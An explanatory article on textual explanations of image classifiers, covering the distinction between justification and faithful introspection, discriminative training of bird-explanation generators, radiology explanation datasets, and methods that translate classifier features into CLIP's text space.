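# Textual explanations of image classifiers and how to verify them

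## What is a textual explanation of an image classifier?

An image classifier is a program that sorts pictures into a fixed list of classes, such as bird species or kinds of skin lesion. It outputs a label, usually with a score, but gives no reason. A textual explanation puts a reason into words. For example, a bird classifier's label "western grebe" might come with the explanation "red eye", and a lesion classifier's label "malignant" with "uneven border". *Zero-Shot Textual Explanations via Translating Decision-Critical Features* (Yamauchi, Kera and Kawamoto, 2025) describes the purpose of textual explanations as revealing the visual evidence behind a prediction, so that people can judge whether the classifier relies on meaningful patterns and debug it when it does not.

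Some systems produce explanations by attaching a text generator to the classifier and training it on sentences that people wrote. Others start from a concept bank, a list of candidate words or phrases, and pick the entries that score best for the image or the class. A general multimodal model (one that accepts both pictures and text) can also give the label and the reason together, without a separate classifier. *Explaining is Harder Than Predicting Alone* (2026) uses this approach, prompting the model for a free sentence, a short list of observable features or a set of if-then rules.

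Kayser (2025), in *Language as Interface to Medical Image Representation Learning*, distinguishes systems that predict a label and then explain it from systems that write an explanation first and derive the label from it. In the first kind, the label does not depend on the generated text, so the text could be wrong about the reason without affecting the label.

### From an image to a class score

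Most modern classifiers work in two stages. An encoder f, which is a large neural network, turns the image x into a feature vector z = f(x), a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers. A classification head g then turns z into one score per class, called a logit, so that y = g(z) is the list of scores. The classifier predicts the class with the highest score. The head is often linear, which means it multiplies each number in z by a weight for the class, sums the products, and adds a constant. The score for class c is then w_c · z + b_c, where w_c holds the weights and b_c is the constant.

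Training adjusts the encoder and the head until the right class tends to score highest on labelled pictures. This process uses no language. The program represents class names as index numbers, and no coordinate of z is named "red eye" or anything similar. A coordinate might respond to red eyes, to both red eyes and red buoys, or to a texture with no short name in English. A textual explanation has to translate these unnamed numbers into words.

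An attribution map, also called a saliency map, explains a classifier's output without words. It is a heat map laid over the picture that scores how much each region contributed to the output. Kayser describes two broad ways to compute one. A program can alter parts of the input and record how the output changes, or it can calculate the gradient of the class score with respect to the pixels, which measures how much a small change in each pixel would move the score. Agarwal, Semenov and Lotter (2023), in *Representing visual classification as a linear combination of words*, point out that such maps address "where" and not "what". If the map highlights a grebe's head, the relevant feature could be the colour of the eye, the edge of the black cap or the shape of the bill, and the user has to guess which.

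Many methods that produce words rely on a second model with a joint image-text space, a vector space in which images and matching phrases lie close together. The best-known such model is CLIP (contrastive language-image pre-training), which OpenAI released in 2021. It has one encoder for images and one for text, and both output vectors with the same number of dimensions. Cosine similarity, cos(a, b) = a · b / (‖a‖ ‖b‖), measures how close two vectors are. It is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles.

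Training uses pictures with captions. For each batch of N pairs, the program computes all N × N similarities between pictures and captions, then adjusts both encoders so that the true pairs score high and the mismatched ones score low. *Generative Models* (2026) gives the example of the phrase "a photo of a cat" and a photograph of a cat, which have very similar vectors after training. The method has changed little since CLIP, but the scale has grown. *Clipstral* (2026), from Mistral, reports training on a pool of about 7.6 billion image-text pairs, with roughly 150,000 pairs per step and a shared space of 1,024 dimensions.

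Such a space lets a program score any phrase against any picture without special training for that phrase. Two obstacles prevent the best-scoring phrases from serving directly as the explanation. First, a classifier trained only on images has its own feature space, which must be mapped to the joint one. Second, a phrase can match the image without describing what drove the prediction. *Zero-Shot Faithful Textual Explanations via Directional-Derivative Influence on Predictions* (Yamauchi, Kera and Kawamoto, 2026) therefore calls the similarity between phrase and image correlational. For example, the word "cushions" can match a photograph of a cat on a sofa quite well even if the cushions had no influence on the prediction.

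### Description, definition and explanation

*Generating Visual Explanations* (Hendricks, Akata and colleagues, 2016), which presented an early model for writing sentences about birds, drew a distinction between descriptions, definitions and explanations that the field still uses. A description is true of the image, a definition is true of the class, and an explanation has to connect the two by naming a discriminative feature (a visible property that separates the class from others it could be confused with) that is also present in the image. In a photograph of a cat on cushions, for example, "cushions" describes part of the image but doesn't explain the label "cat", because cushions don't distinguish cats from other animals.

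Their example is the western grebe, a slender black-and-white waterbird. A captioning program might call it a large bird on the water with a white neck and a black back. That description could be accurate, but it would also fit a Laysan albatross, a large seabird of the Pacific. An explanation in their sense mentions the grebe's "long white neck, pointy yellow beak, and a red eye". The red eye does much to distinguish the grebe from the albatross. The bill helps too, since All About Birds' *Laysan Albatross Photo Gallery* describes the albatross's bill as thick, hooked and pale.

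Definitions have the opposite problem, because they can mention features of the class that the image doesn't show. Many downy woodpeckers have a red spot on the head, for example, but some photographs show a bird without one. For those photographs, a sentence that mentions the spot gives a reason that isn't there. Hendricks and colleagues also describe a sentence that fits its image but explains nothing, which says that a bird is a Geococcyx (a roadrunner) because it has brown feathers and a brown crown. Both details may be right, but they also fit many other birds.

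Whether a feature is discriminative depends on the alternatives. A red eye separates a western grebe from a Laysan albatross, but not from Clark's grebe, which also has one. According to eBird, the Cornell Lab of Ornithology's database of bird sightings, the two grebes are very similar and sometimes produce intermediate birds that observers should leave unidentified. The black cap helps tell them apart. It extends down around the eye on the western grebe but, according to All About Birds' *Western Grebe Similar Species Comparison*, not on Clark's. So "because it has a red eye" can be a good explanation from a classifier whose classes leave out Clark's grebe and a poor one from a classifier that includes it, even when the photograph and the correct label are the same.

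### Justification and introspection

The word "because" is also ambiguous. Hendricks and colleagues contrast two ways to finish the sentence "This is a western grebe because…". The ending "it has red eyes" is what they call justification, which shows the user how the visual evidence fits the label. The ending "filter 2 has a high activation" is what they call introspection, which describes how the network arrived at its output. They chose to work on justification, reasoning that people without detailed knowledge of computer vision would find it more useful.

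That choice has a longer history. Biran and McKeown (2017) argue in *Human-Centric Justification of Machine Learning Predictions* that most users could not follow how a modern model works, even if someone explained it openly, and that these users need a narrative about the evidence rather than the model. More recently, Muralidharan and Savulescu (2026) make an ethical case for the same preference in *All you need is…. justification*. They argue that procedural fairness, trustworthiness and the ability to contest a decision depend less on seeing how an algorithm works than on understanding why its decision is correct.

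This is a reasonable position for someone who wants to contest a decision, but it leaves a gap when the label is wrong. There is then no true explanation of why the label is correct, but a fluent text generator can still write something that reads like one.

In *Textual Explanations for Self-Driving Vehicles*, Kim, Rohrbach and colleagues (2018) describe different uses for the two kinds of explanation. Their system drives a car and comments on what it does. Rationalizations, which justify an action after the fact, can help passengers accept the vehicle. Introspective explanations are based on the system's internal state, and people need them to anticipate what the car will do next. The difficulty is finding examples to learn from. Kim and colleagues asked people to watch dashboard video as if they were driving instructors and write down why the driver acted. Those sentences are themselves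 an observer's rationalizations, and nobody can collect a human account of what the neural controller computed. The same holds for image classifiers. A birder can write down why a bird is a grebe, but not why the network classified it as one.

Users cannot tell from the wording alone which kind of explanation they have received. "Because it has a red eye" could be about grebes or about the classifier, and most readers will probably take it as both.

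Explanations also differ in scope. A local explanation covers one prediction, while a task-level explanation covers how the classifier separates the classes in general. In Agarwal and colleagues' example of skin lesions, a local explanation would indicate why one lesion is classified as malignant, and a task-level one would convey how malignant and benign lesions differ overall. They consider task-level explanations especially useful for auditing a model or its data, since an auditor is looking for general patterns rather than single cases. A task-level explanation describes one classifier and may stop being true when somebody retrains it. This distinguishes it from a definition, with which it is easily confused because both generalise over a class. A definition of the western grebe describes the bird and stays the same whatever any classifier does.

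### Three checks

These distinctions give three separate ways to judge an explanation. It is image-accurate if the features it names are visible in the image, domain-correct if experts accept those features as evidence for the class, and faithful if it names what the classifier used to reach its output. Anyone with the photograph can check image accuracy, and a specialist or someone with a field guide can check domain correctness. Checking faithfulness requires information about the classifier, which neither the photograph nor the field guide contains.

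An invented example shows how much the answers can differ. Suppose a classifier has only two classes, western grebe and Laysan albatross, and the person who gathered the training pictures photographed all the grebes on lakes and all the albatrosses on their nests, on dry ground. The mistake would be easy to make, since western grebes rarely come ashore, as All About Birds' *Western Grebe* notes, and Laysan albatrosses nest on the ground. In these pictures, the presence of water predicts the label perfectly.

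Suppose the feature vector has just two coordinates, each either 0 or 1: one for water in the background and one for a red eye. (Real feature vectors are never this easy to interpret.) After training, the head computes the grebe score as 4 × water + 0 × red eye and gives the albatross a constant score of 2. A new photograph shows a grebe on a lake with its eye visible. Both coordinates are 1, so the grebe score is 4 and the system classifies the bird as a grebe. A text generator attached to the system then writes: "This is a western grebe because it has a red eye."

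The eye is red and visible, so the sentence is image-accurate. Birders accept that a red eye distinguishes this species from the albatross, so the sentence is also domain-correct. But the explanation is unfaithful, because the eye had no effect on the output. Retouching the photograph to make the eye brown leaves the scores at 4 for grebe and 2 for albatross. Replacing the lake with grass, with the eye unchanged, lowers the grebe score to 0, so the classifier returns "albatross".

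"Because it is on the water" would have been the faithful sentence. It is also image-accurate, but it fails on domain correctness because albatrosses forage at sea and water doesn't distinguish the two birds. An expert grading the two sentences would prefer the one about the eye, but a developer would learn far more from the one about the water, since it exposes a shortcut, an incidental cue that the classifier uses because it correlates with the label.

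Kayser makes a similar point with a chest X-ray. A model predicts pneumonia and adds that an opacity (a pale, clouded area) in the right lower lung suggests it. This explanation is faithful but factually wrong if the model placed the opacity in the right lung when it is in the left, and factually right but unfaithful if the model placed it in the left lung when it is in the right. Kayser uses a single property, correctness, for factual accuracy. Splitting it into image accuracy and domain correctness helps to locate the error. The faithful explanation lacks image accuracy because it names the wrong lung, but it is still correct about the domain, since an opacity in either lung is accepted evidence of pneumonia. *Benchmarking Faithfulness* (2023) likewise warns against confusing faithfulness with giving valid arguments for solving the task.

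### Plausibility

An explanation is plausible when people find it convincing. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes plausibility from faithfulness for language systems, and the distinction applies unchanged to images. Plausibility depends on the audience. Someone who knows little about birds might accept that a bird is a grebe "because of its webbed feet", although grebes have lobed toes and a swimming bird's feet are under water. The explanation is plausible to that person but neither domain-correct nor image-accurate.

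Jacovi and Goldberg single out text generators trained on human-written explanations, because this training rewards sentences that resemble what a person would say. That favours plausibility but does not guarantee faithfulness. They conclude that tests of faithfulness should not rely on human judgements of an explanation's quality, since people who understood the model well enough to judge would not need the explanation. Measuring whether users make better decisions with the explanation does not test faithfulness either. In their hypothetical example, a system highlights random meaningful words when its answer is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the answers that came with meaningful words highlighted, and their decisions would improve, even though the highlights had nothing to do with how the system reached its answers.

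An unfaithful explanation is most dangerous when someone acts on it as well as on the label. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a judge who reads a prediction that a defendant will reoffend and believes the accompanying explanation describes the model's actual reasoning. They suggest that the worst explanation in this case may be one that is plausible but unfaithful.

They also argue that it is more useful to ask how faithful a method is, on which models and for which kinds of input, than to treat faithfulness as all or nothing. Any explanation short enough to read leaves something out, so one can always find an input where it fails. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes that nobody can observe a model's decision process directly, so researchers estimate faithfulness with proxies that rest on different assumptions, and the proxies' results can vary from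 one task or model to another.

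## How is a model trained to name the features that set a class apart?

A text generator can learn to write about birds by imitating sentences that people wrote. But imitation alone tends to produce descriptions that don't set a species apart, because much of what people write about one bird is true of many others. In their 2016 system, Hendricks and colleagues added a second objective, which required each generated sentence to contain enough information for a program to guess the species.

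They used Caltech-UCSD Birds (CUB), a set of 11,788 photographs of 200 North American bird species. Another group of researchers had collected five sentences describing each photograph, with details such as a cone-shaped beak or a black face patch. The people who wrote these descriptions weren't asked to explain why a bird belonged to its species.

### The sentence generator

The system starts with a bird classifier that labels 84% of CUB photographs correctly. It passes the classifier's predicted species and an 8,192-number feature vector from the layer before the output to a text generator. The generator consists of two stacked LSTMs (long short-term memory networks, which process a sequence one step at a time and carry forward a summary of the earlier steps). The lower LSTM receives the previous word. The upper one combines the lower one's output with the feature vector and predicted species,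 then gives every word in the vocabulary a probability of coming next. The program draws a word from these probabilities, feeds it back in, and repeats until it draws an end marker.

The generator receives the label so it can settle doubtful cases. From the image alone, it might mistake a red eye for a red eyebrow, but the species makes one much more likely than the other.

The relevance loss trains the generator to imitate the human sentences. For an image I of species C, with a human sentence made of the words w_0, w_1 and so on, it is

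L_rel = −(1/N) Σ_n Σ_t log p(w_{t+1} | w_0, …, w_t, I, C)

where the outer sum runs over the N examples in a batch and the inner one over the words. If the generator gives the human's next word a probability of 0.9, that word adds about 0.11 to the loss. At a probability of 0.5 it adds about 0.69. Hendricks and colleagues print the formula without the minus sign but minimise the result, which would make the human sentences less likely, so the minus sign belongs there. Nothing in this loss favours discriminative features. A correct guess of "wings" counts as much as an equally confident guess of "red".

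### The discriminative loss

For the second objective, Hendricks and colleagues trained a separate LSTM to name the species from a human sentence alone. It was right for 22% of new sentences, compared with 0.5% for random guessing among 200 species. They suggest that the figure is low because many of the sentences, such as one about a white bird with grey wings, fit several species. They then froze this text classifier and used it to score the generator's output. The reward for a generated sentence w̃ is the probability that the text classifier gives to the correct species:

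R_D(w̃) = p(C | w̃)

The text classifier receives no image, so the sentence itself has to carry the information about the species. The full loss combines the two objectives, with λ setting how much the reward counts:

L = L_rel − λ · E[R_D(w̃)]

Here E stands for the average over sentences that the generator might produce. Ordinary training cannot handle this term directly. It works by computing how the loss responds to a tiny change in each weight, but drawing a word is an all-or-nothing choice, so the reward of a sentence already drawn has no usable gradient. Hendricks and colleagues got around this with REINFORCE, a method from reinforcement learning. The average reward is the sum of p(w̃) · R_D(w̃) over all possible sentences, and only p(w̃) depends on the generator's weights. Since the gradient of p equals p times the gradient of log p, it follows that

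∇E[R_D(w̃)] = E[R_D(w̃) · ∇log p(w̃)]

The right-hand side is easy to estimate. The program samples a sentence, gets its reward, and multiplies the reward by the gradient of the sentence's log-probability. Over many samples, sentences with high rewards become more likely.

Suppose a photograph shows a bronzed cowbird, which is black with a red eye, and the generator can write only two sentences. It writes "this is a black bird" with probability 0.8 and "this bird has a red eye" with probability 0.2. If the text classifier has learned that the first sentence fits ten species equally well and the second fits two, the rewards are 0.1 for "black bird" and 0.5 for "red eye".

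Suppose a is the generator's internal score for the "red eye" sentence and the other score is fixed. A small increase in a changes the log-probability of "red eye" at a rate of 1 − 0.2 = 0.8 and that of "black bird" at a rate of −0.2. A sample of "red eye" therefore contributes 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 to the gradient, and a sample of "black bird" contributes 0.1 × (−0.2) = −0.02. The average, weighted by how often each sentence is sampled, is 0.2 × 0.4 + 0.8 × (−0.02) = 0.064. This is positive, so training raises a. A step of that size lifts the probability of "red eye" from 20% to about 21%, and further steps raise it more, while the relevance loss pulls the output back towards the human wording.

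That calculation didn't use the photograph, so "red eye" would earn 0.5 even if the cowbird had turned its head away. It also didn't use any information about how the bird classifier arrived at its label. The reward favours sentences distinctive of the species, which helps with domain correctness but not with faithfulness. Image accuracy depends on the relevance loss.

### Results on birds

Hendricks and colleagues compared the full system with four reduced versions. Their main automatic measure was CIDEr, which counts the word sequences that a generated sentence shares with the human sentences for the same image and gives rare sequences more weight. To measure class rank, they ranked all 200 species by how similar their human sentences were to each generated sentence, then recorded the rank of the correct species, where 1 is best. Two experienced bird watchers also ranked the five versions'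 sentences from 1 (best) to 5 for a random sample of 91 images.

| Version | Input to the generator | Discriminative loss | CIDEr | Class rank | Bird watchers' mean rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Description | image | no | 42.0 | 24.43 | 3.11 |
| Definition | label | no | 43.8 | 15.82 | 2.92 |
| Explanation-label | image and label | no | 44.7 | 17.69 | 2.97 |
| Explanation-discriminative | image | yes | 51.9 | 19.80 | 3.22 |
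| Explanation (full system) | image and label | yes | 56.7 | 13.12 | 2.78 |

The full system did best on every measure. Most of the gain in CIDEr comes from the discriminative loss, and either the loss or the label improves the class rank. The text classifier recognised the species from 59% of the full system's sentences, compared with 22% for the description version. Hendricks and colleagues point out that this comparison is not fair, because the generator was trained to write sentences that this same classifier would recognise.

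The definition version receives no image, so it writes the same sentence for every photograph of a species. It still beat the description version on CIDEr, which is meant to measure how well a sentence fits its image. Knowing the species is evidently enough to predict much of what people write about a photograph.

The bird watchers also ranked the definition version close to the full system. Their average ranks were 2.92 and 2.78, a gap of 0.14 places, which is small enough to be chance. If the watchers had ranked at random, the difference between any two versions would have had a standard deviation of about 0.23 places over 91 images, or about 0.17 if each watcher had ranked every image independently. The paper's text describes the description version as the runner-up, but its figures put the definition version second.

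So these rankings are weak evidence that the explanations were better, and they also show a problem with using expert preference as a test. Experts can be almost as satisfied with a sentence written without the photograph as with one written with it, provided that it lists credible field marks. The bird watchers ranked the explanation-discriminative version last, although its CIDEr score was the second highest, and they ranked all three versions that received the label above the two that did not. They seem to have rewarded knowledge of the species, which a generator can get from the label alone.

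### Features that are not in the picture

The label also causes the system's main failure, which is describing features that aren't in the image. Hendricks and colleagues showed this by giving the generator a photograph of one species and the label of another. Given a cliff swallow and the label "painted bunting", it described "a red belly and a blue head", which are the bunting's colours. For a Baltimore oriole with the same false label, it mentioned red and yellow, which are close to the oriole's orange, so the image still had some influence.

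The failure also occurs when the label is right. In *FLEX*, Wickramanayake, Hsu and Lee (2019) ran the 2016 model on two photographs of Le Conte's sparrow. It mentioned black streaks on the crown both times, although the bird's pose hid them in the second photograph. In *Grounding Visual Explanations (Extended Abstract)*, Hendricks, Hu and colleagues (2017) traced the problem to a conflict between the two aims. If most photographs of a species show a distinctive feature, a generator can mention it every time, whatever the current photograph contains, and usually be right.

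Their remedy, which Hendricks, Hu and colleagues (2018), in *Grounding Visual Explanations*, developed in full, was to let the old generator write many sentences and have a second model choose among them. They called this second model a phrase-critic. The procedure has five steps:

1. The 2016 model samples 100 candidate sentences for the photograph.
2. A set of grammar rules extracts the phrases that name a feature, such as "red beak" or "black face".
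3. A grounding model from earlier work, which locates phrases in pictures, finds the best-matching box in the photograph for each phrase and scores the match.
4. The phrase-critic takes all the phrases, boxes and match scores for a sentence and turns them into one relevance score.
5. The program discards sentences that the generator considers too improbable, then picks the one with the highest relevance score.

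The raw match scores are not simply averaged because they are not comparable across body parts. A correct "yellow belly" can score far below a correct "yellow eye", because a belly has less definite edges. The improbability filter is needed because the phrase-critic doesn't check grammar and would accept a sentence that contains "long neck" twice.

To train the phrase-critic, Hendricks and colleagues needed sentences that were wrong in small ways. They took human sentences and swapped a colour, a size or a body part, so that "red head" became "black head" and "yellow belly" became "yellow beak". Each image got ten such sentences. The training loss compares the score S_pos of a correct sentence with the score S_neg of an altered one:

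L_rank = max(0, S_neg − S_pos + 1)

The loss is zero when the correct sentence scores at least 1 higher than the other sentence. If the scores are 1.2 and 0.5, the difference is 0.7 and the loss is 0.3, so training pushes the two scores further apart.

In a check of 100 images for the 2017 version, 85% of the features named were in the picture, up from 79% when the program chose the most fluent candidate. For the 2018 version, workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, checked the phrases for 2,000 images. The share of correct phrases rose only slightly, from 76.6% to 78.0%. The share of sentences with no wrong phrase rose more, from 52.1% to 62.0% in the paper's table (its text gives 51.5% and 59.7%). Ranking by the average raw match score did slightly worse than ranking by fluency alone, so the training on altered sentences mattered.

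This is an improvement, but about four in ten sentences still contained an error. In one case, the chosen sentence described a bird holding a red fruit as having a red beak.

The system also draws the boxes on the photograph, showing where the grounding model located each phrase. A box around the eye, next to the words "red eye", can be mistaken for an attribution map. But the grounding model has no connection to the bird classifier's decision, so the classifier could have ignored the eye.

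The phrase-critic can also explain why the bird does not belong to some other species, which the 2016 system could not do. The program takes features from an explanation of a similar-looking bird of that species and finds the one that scores lowest on the photograph. A crested auklet, for example, is not a red-faced cormorant because it does not have a long flat bill.

### Putting the answer and the reason in one sequence

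In the systems above, one model chooses the label and another writes about it. Sammani, Mukherjee and Deligiannis (2022), in *NLX-GPT*, objected that this separation disconnects the explanation from the reasoning behind the answer. They instead use a single language model to write both the answer and the explanation. CLIP's image encoder turns the picture into vectors, and a small version of the language model GPT-2 generates text from them. According to *The Illusion of Competence* (2024), the output is a single string of the form "the answer is [answer] because [explanation]". The training loss is again the relevance loss, summed over the words of both the answer and the explanation.

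Sammani and colleagues trained the model first on ordinary captions and then on human explanations. Most of their tests involved questions about pictures, but one dataset, ACT-X, is close to image classification. In it, the model has to name the activity in a photograph and say why. Human raters gave the model a score of 89.0 on ACT-X, compared with 38.2 for an earlier two-model system. In question answering, the combined model was 83.1% accurate, compared with 80.5% for the best previous system.

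They call the model faithful, on the grounds that the answer and the explanation come out of the same process. That does not follow. A language model writes from left to right, so the probability of the whole output splits into two factors:

p(answer, reason | image) = p(answer | image) · p(reason | answer, image)

The model writes its answer before the word "because", so the explanation that follows cannot have influenced the answer. Since the two share weights, they could draw on the same visual evidence, but the loss does not require this. Sammani and colleagues mention that a user can paste in another system's answer and have NLX-GPT explain it. A model that can give reasons for an answer it did not produce is doing justification in the sense of the 2016 paper.

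One of their tests closely resembles the discriminative reward. They gave a separate language model the explanation and any accompanying question, but not the answer, and checked whether it could recover the answer. On ACT-X it succeeded for 48% of the generated explanations and 65% of the human ones. The test measures how well a reason fits an answer, but a made-up reason could pass it.

### Reasons taken from radiology reports

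Human explanations are expensive to collect, especially from doctors, but radiologists already write them in their reports. A radiologist might write that an opacity at the base of the right lung is "worrisome for" pneumonia, which gives both a diagnosis and the evidence for it. *Explaining Chest X-ray Pathologies in Natural Language* (Kayser, Emde and colleagues, 2022) extracts such sentences from the 227,827 reports of MIMIC-CXR, a public collection of chest X-rays, to create a dataset of natural language explanations (NLEs) called MIMIC-NLE.

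The difficult part was telling the evidence from the diagnosis. An existing program, CheXbert, detects which of 14 findings a sentence mentions, but not how they relate. If a sentence mentions both consolidation (lung tissue filled with fluid) and pneumonia, the consolidation is almost always the evidence. If it mentions consolidation and atelectasis (partial collapse of the lung), the consolidation could be evidence for the atelectasis, or both could be possible readings of a third finding. Kayser and colleagues worked with a radiologist to draw a graph of the reliable relationships, and derived 12 rules from it. The rules yielded 38,003 explanations. One of the team checked 100 of them and judged 92 correct.

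Their models follow the 2016 pattern. An image classifier rates each of ten findings as negative, uncertain or positive. For each finding rated uncertain or positive, a text generator receives the image features, all the ratings and the name of the finding, and writes a sentence. Training also adjusts the classifier to reduce errors in the sentence, which is meant to make the classifier's features carry the evidence that radiologists cite. This adjustment improved the classifier slightly with one of the three generators they tried, from 65.2 to 66.4 on a scale where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect, but made it worse with the other two.

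A clinician then rated explanations for 50 scans from 1 to 5, without knowing which came from the original reports. The models' explanations averaged between 2.60 and 2.90, and the radiologists' own sentences averaged only 3.20. Kayser and colleagues attribute the radiologists' low score mainly to disagreement between the clinician and the radiologists, who sometimes knew more about the patient. Some of the original sentences also described a change since an earlier scan, which nobody can see in a single image. A generator trained on such sentences can learn to report changes even though it receives only one scan.

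The automatic scores were no better a guide. Kayser and colleagues checked whether each generated sentence cited the same findings as the radiologist's. The generator that scored best on this check got the clinician's worst rating. It tended to mention lung opacity, which is the evidence in most of the dataset's sentences, so its vague answers were usually correct. MIMIC-NLE nevertheless became a standard resource, and researchers later used a model trained on it to study how explanations affect clinicians' decisions.

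### Multimodal models that reason before they answer

General multimodal models can already write about pictures, so they need far fewer examples. In *Fine-R1*, He, Geng and Peng (2026) taught one to identify fine-grained classes, such as types of bird, car and flower, with only 404 worked rationales. Each rationale describes the picture, lists the most likely candidates, compares them and then names the class. A larger model wrote the rationales using visual features it had selected when given the correct label. *Fine-R1* kept only rationales that listed the correct class as a candidate and ended on it.

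The model was then trained with reinforcement learning, which rewarded correct names. Training also favoured responses that were much more probable for the given picture than for a picture of the most similar other class. Unlike the 2016 reward, this comparison depends on the image, so a response equally probable for both pictures gains nothing from it. On multiple-choice questions about CUB, the larger version of Fine-R1 correctly named 90.5% of birds from species it had trained on and 87.5% of those from species it had not. The model it started from scored 70.5% and 66.3%.

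These figures concern the names. Neither the filter on the rationales nor the reward checked whether a feature such as a yellow throat was visible. *TaxonRL* (2026) warns that a model can tell two species apart for the wrong reasons, so it rewards intermediate steps, requiring the model to get the family and genus right before the species. This makes the model's steps easier to check, but a correct genus is not evidence that the model used the right features.

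Two later papers use a more general form of the idea behind the 2016 reward, that the text must convey the information by itself. *CapRL* (2025) trains a captioning model by giving its caption to a language model that receives no image, and testing whether that model can answer questions about the picture. *Self-Rewarding Vision-Language Model via Reasoning Decomposition* (2025) has a single model describe the picture and then answer from the description alone. A caption must contain more information to answer questions with many different answers than to identify a species, because a stock phrase about the species will not answer them.

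There is evidence that the written reasons often do not contribute to the label. *Can Textual Reasoning Improve the Performance of MLLMs on Fine-grained Visual Classification?* (Zhu, Su and Liu, 2026) compared direct answers with answers given after written reasoning on aircraft, flowers, cars and pets. For one widely used model, average accuracy fell from 57.7% to 51.8% when it reasoned first, although accuracy on pets rose. When a model was rewarded in training only for the correct label and format, its accuracy improved while its reasoning became shorter, and forcing it to write more lowered accuracy again. Even training on reasoning written by GPT-4o, a stronger model, gave worse results than training on the answers alone.

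This can be reconciled with the success of Fine-R1, which it seems to contradict. In the Fine-R1 paper, He and colleagues also found that telling an untrained model to think step by step made almost no difference (74.7% against 74.8%), and their gains came from training it in a particular kind of comparison. Zhu and colleagues' result is more troubling for explanations, because if a model can drop most of its stated reasons and classify better, those reasons probably did not produce the label.

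### What the models inherit from human-written text

People describe what they notice in a picture and have words for, but a classifier may rely on something else. Wickramanayake and colleagues give the example of a cardinal, which people recognise by the black patch on its face. Covering the patch lowered their classifier's confidence in the label from 96% to 77%, but covering the crown instead lowered it to 67%. A generator trained on human descriptions would tend to mention the patch, and a birder would accept that explanation, even though the crown mattered more to this classifier.

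The training data also lack explanations of mistakes. Hendricks and colleagues trained their generator with the true species as input, and Kayser and colleagues used the true diagnosis. When the classifier is wrong, the generator receives a false label, which never happened in training, and can only write what people usually write about that class. The swallow with the blue head is an example. Developers most need to know the real reason for a prediction when it is wrong, but evaluations tend to hide this problem. Kayser and colleagues scored explanations only for correct predictions, and Sammani and colleagues did the same in one of their two sets of results.

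The newest systems still depend on text written by people. A model wrote Fine-R1's rationales, but it had learned to write from human text, and the filter removed every rationale that led to a wrong name. In radiology, *Interleaving anatomical inspection and diagnostic reasoning for explainable radiology report generation* (2026) adds information about where each finding lies in the body, but still trains on the reports in MIMIC-CXR.

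In *WeNLEX*, Rio-Torto, Cardoso and Teixeira (2026) tried to rely less on human explanations. Like Jacovi and Goldberg, they doubt that training on such explanations yields faithful ones, since it assumes that the classifier reasons as the annotators do. Their generator learns style from just five human explanations per diagnosis. For content, a second network turns each generated explanation into an X-ray image, which the classifier then processes. Training rewards explanations whose images produce features and a diagnosis similar to those the classifier produced for the original scan, even when its diagnosis was wrong.

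The results are mixed. When Rio-Torto and colleagues trained the classifier and the generator together, the explanations matched the classifier's own predicted evidence about as well as those of a fully supervised model, but both scores were very low (10.6 and 10.4 out of 100). When they covered the part of each scan that an explanation referred to, the diagnosis changed for 95.7% of the new explanations and 97.6% of the supervised ones. This test hardly separates good explanations from bad, because an early version that wrote nearly the same sentence for every case of a disease still reached 94.7%. When Rio-Torto and colleagues rewrote the five examples in everyday language, the system learned to explain its diagnoses in everyday language too.

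## How can words be found for a classifier trained only on images?

Other methods find words for an existing classifier without using human explanations or changing its weights. Translating the classifier's features into words has turned out to be easier than telling which of those features affected the label.

### Translating features into CLIP's space

The simplest translation is linear. Moayeri, Rezaei and colleagues (2023), in *Text-To-Concept (and Back) via Cross-Model Alignment*, ran the same photographs through a classifier's encoder f and through CLIP's image encoder E, which gave them a pair of vectors for each photograph. They then looked for a matrix W and a vector b that turn the first vector into a close approximation of the second, by minimising

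(1/N) Σ_x ‖W f(x) + b − E(x)‖²

over N photographs from ImageNet, a standard collection of about 1.2 million training pictures in 1,000 classes. The fit uses no captions. A more flexible map might fit better, but it could also change the meaning of the features, so Moayeri and colleagues allowed only this form, known as an affine map.

The translated vector W f(x) + b lies in the joint image-text space. To explain a prediction, a program inserts each candidate phrase into templates such as "a photo of …", embeds the results with CLIP's text encoder, and picks the phrases with the highest cosine similarity to the translated vector.

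Moayeri and colleagues tested the translation by using it to classify pictures by name. Some of their encoders had learned from ImageNet pictures without class labels, yet after translation they sorted pictures into 17 broad categories, such as insects and carnivores, with 85% accuracy. Most encoders beat CLIP at recognising colours. On a dataset with 28 labelled attributes, a picture with a given attribute scored higher than one without it about 80% of the time. Most encoders were barely better than chance at recognising digits, probably because telling digits apart is of little use for ImageNet. CLIP's text encoder tends to ignore negation, so a phrase such as "no black cap" is unlikely to work as an explanation.

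These tests do not rule out that the translation adds information the classifier lacks. The translation is fitted to predict CLIP's vector, so it can use anything that helps the prediction, including mere correlates. Suppose a classifier's features record that a bird is a grebe but nothing about its surroundings. If most grebes in the training pictures are on water, the best linear fit will translate "grebe" into a vector that also points towards "water", and the word "water" would then match the translated vector.

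The translation also works on the classification head. Moayeri and colleagues translated the weight vector of each class and had a language model turn it into a single word. For three classifiers, people judged between 92% and 95% of these words relevant to pictures of the class. Relevance is a weak test of an explanation, though, because the word "bird" would pass it for any species of bird.

### Translating words into class weights

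*Zero-Shot Natural Language Explanations* (Sammani and Deligiannis, 2025) maps text into the classifier's feature space. A linear head compares the feature vector with each class's weight vector w_c, so the two vectors have the same number of dimensions. Each ImageNet class therefore provides one example of a text paired with a vector in that space, namely the class name and w_c.

They embed "an image of a tench" with a text encoder that has never processed images, then train a small network to turn that embedding into the classifier's weights for "tench". If ŵ_c is the network's output for class c, the loss is

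L = Σ_c (1 − cos(ŵ_c, w_c))

Training takes about ten seconds, since there are only 1,000 examples. The network can then turn any text into a vector and compare it with the features of a picture.

Sammani and Deligiannis generate whole sentences by steering the language model GPT-2 with a few adjustable vectors placed before its text. At each step, the program adds each of the 512 most likely next words to the sentence so far, maps the results into the classifier's space, and measures their similarity to the picture's features. It then adjusts the vectors to favour the words that raise this similarity. After 20 rounds it has 20 sentences and keeps one. This takes about 35 seconds per picture.

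A classifier labelled a picture of a leatherback turtle "volcano". The sentence generated to explain this label mentions fire, lava and a bright red glow, which suggests that the picture's colour misled the classifier. The sentence for a jellyfish mentioned that it glows. Sammani and Deligiannis found that most jellyfish in the ImageNet training pictures glow, so the classifier may have learned to use the glow as a shortcut. A developer could test both hypotheses, for example by changing the colours.

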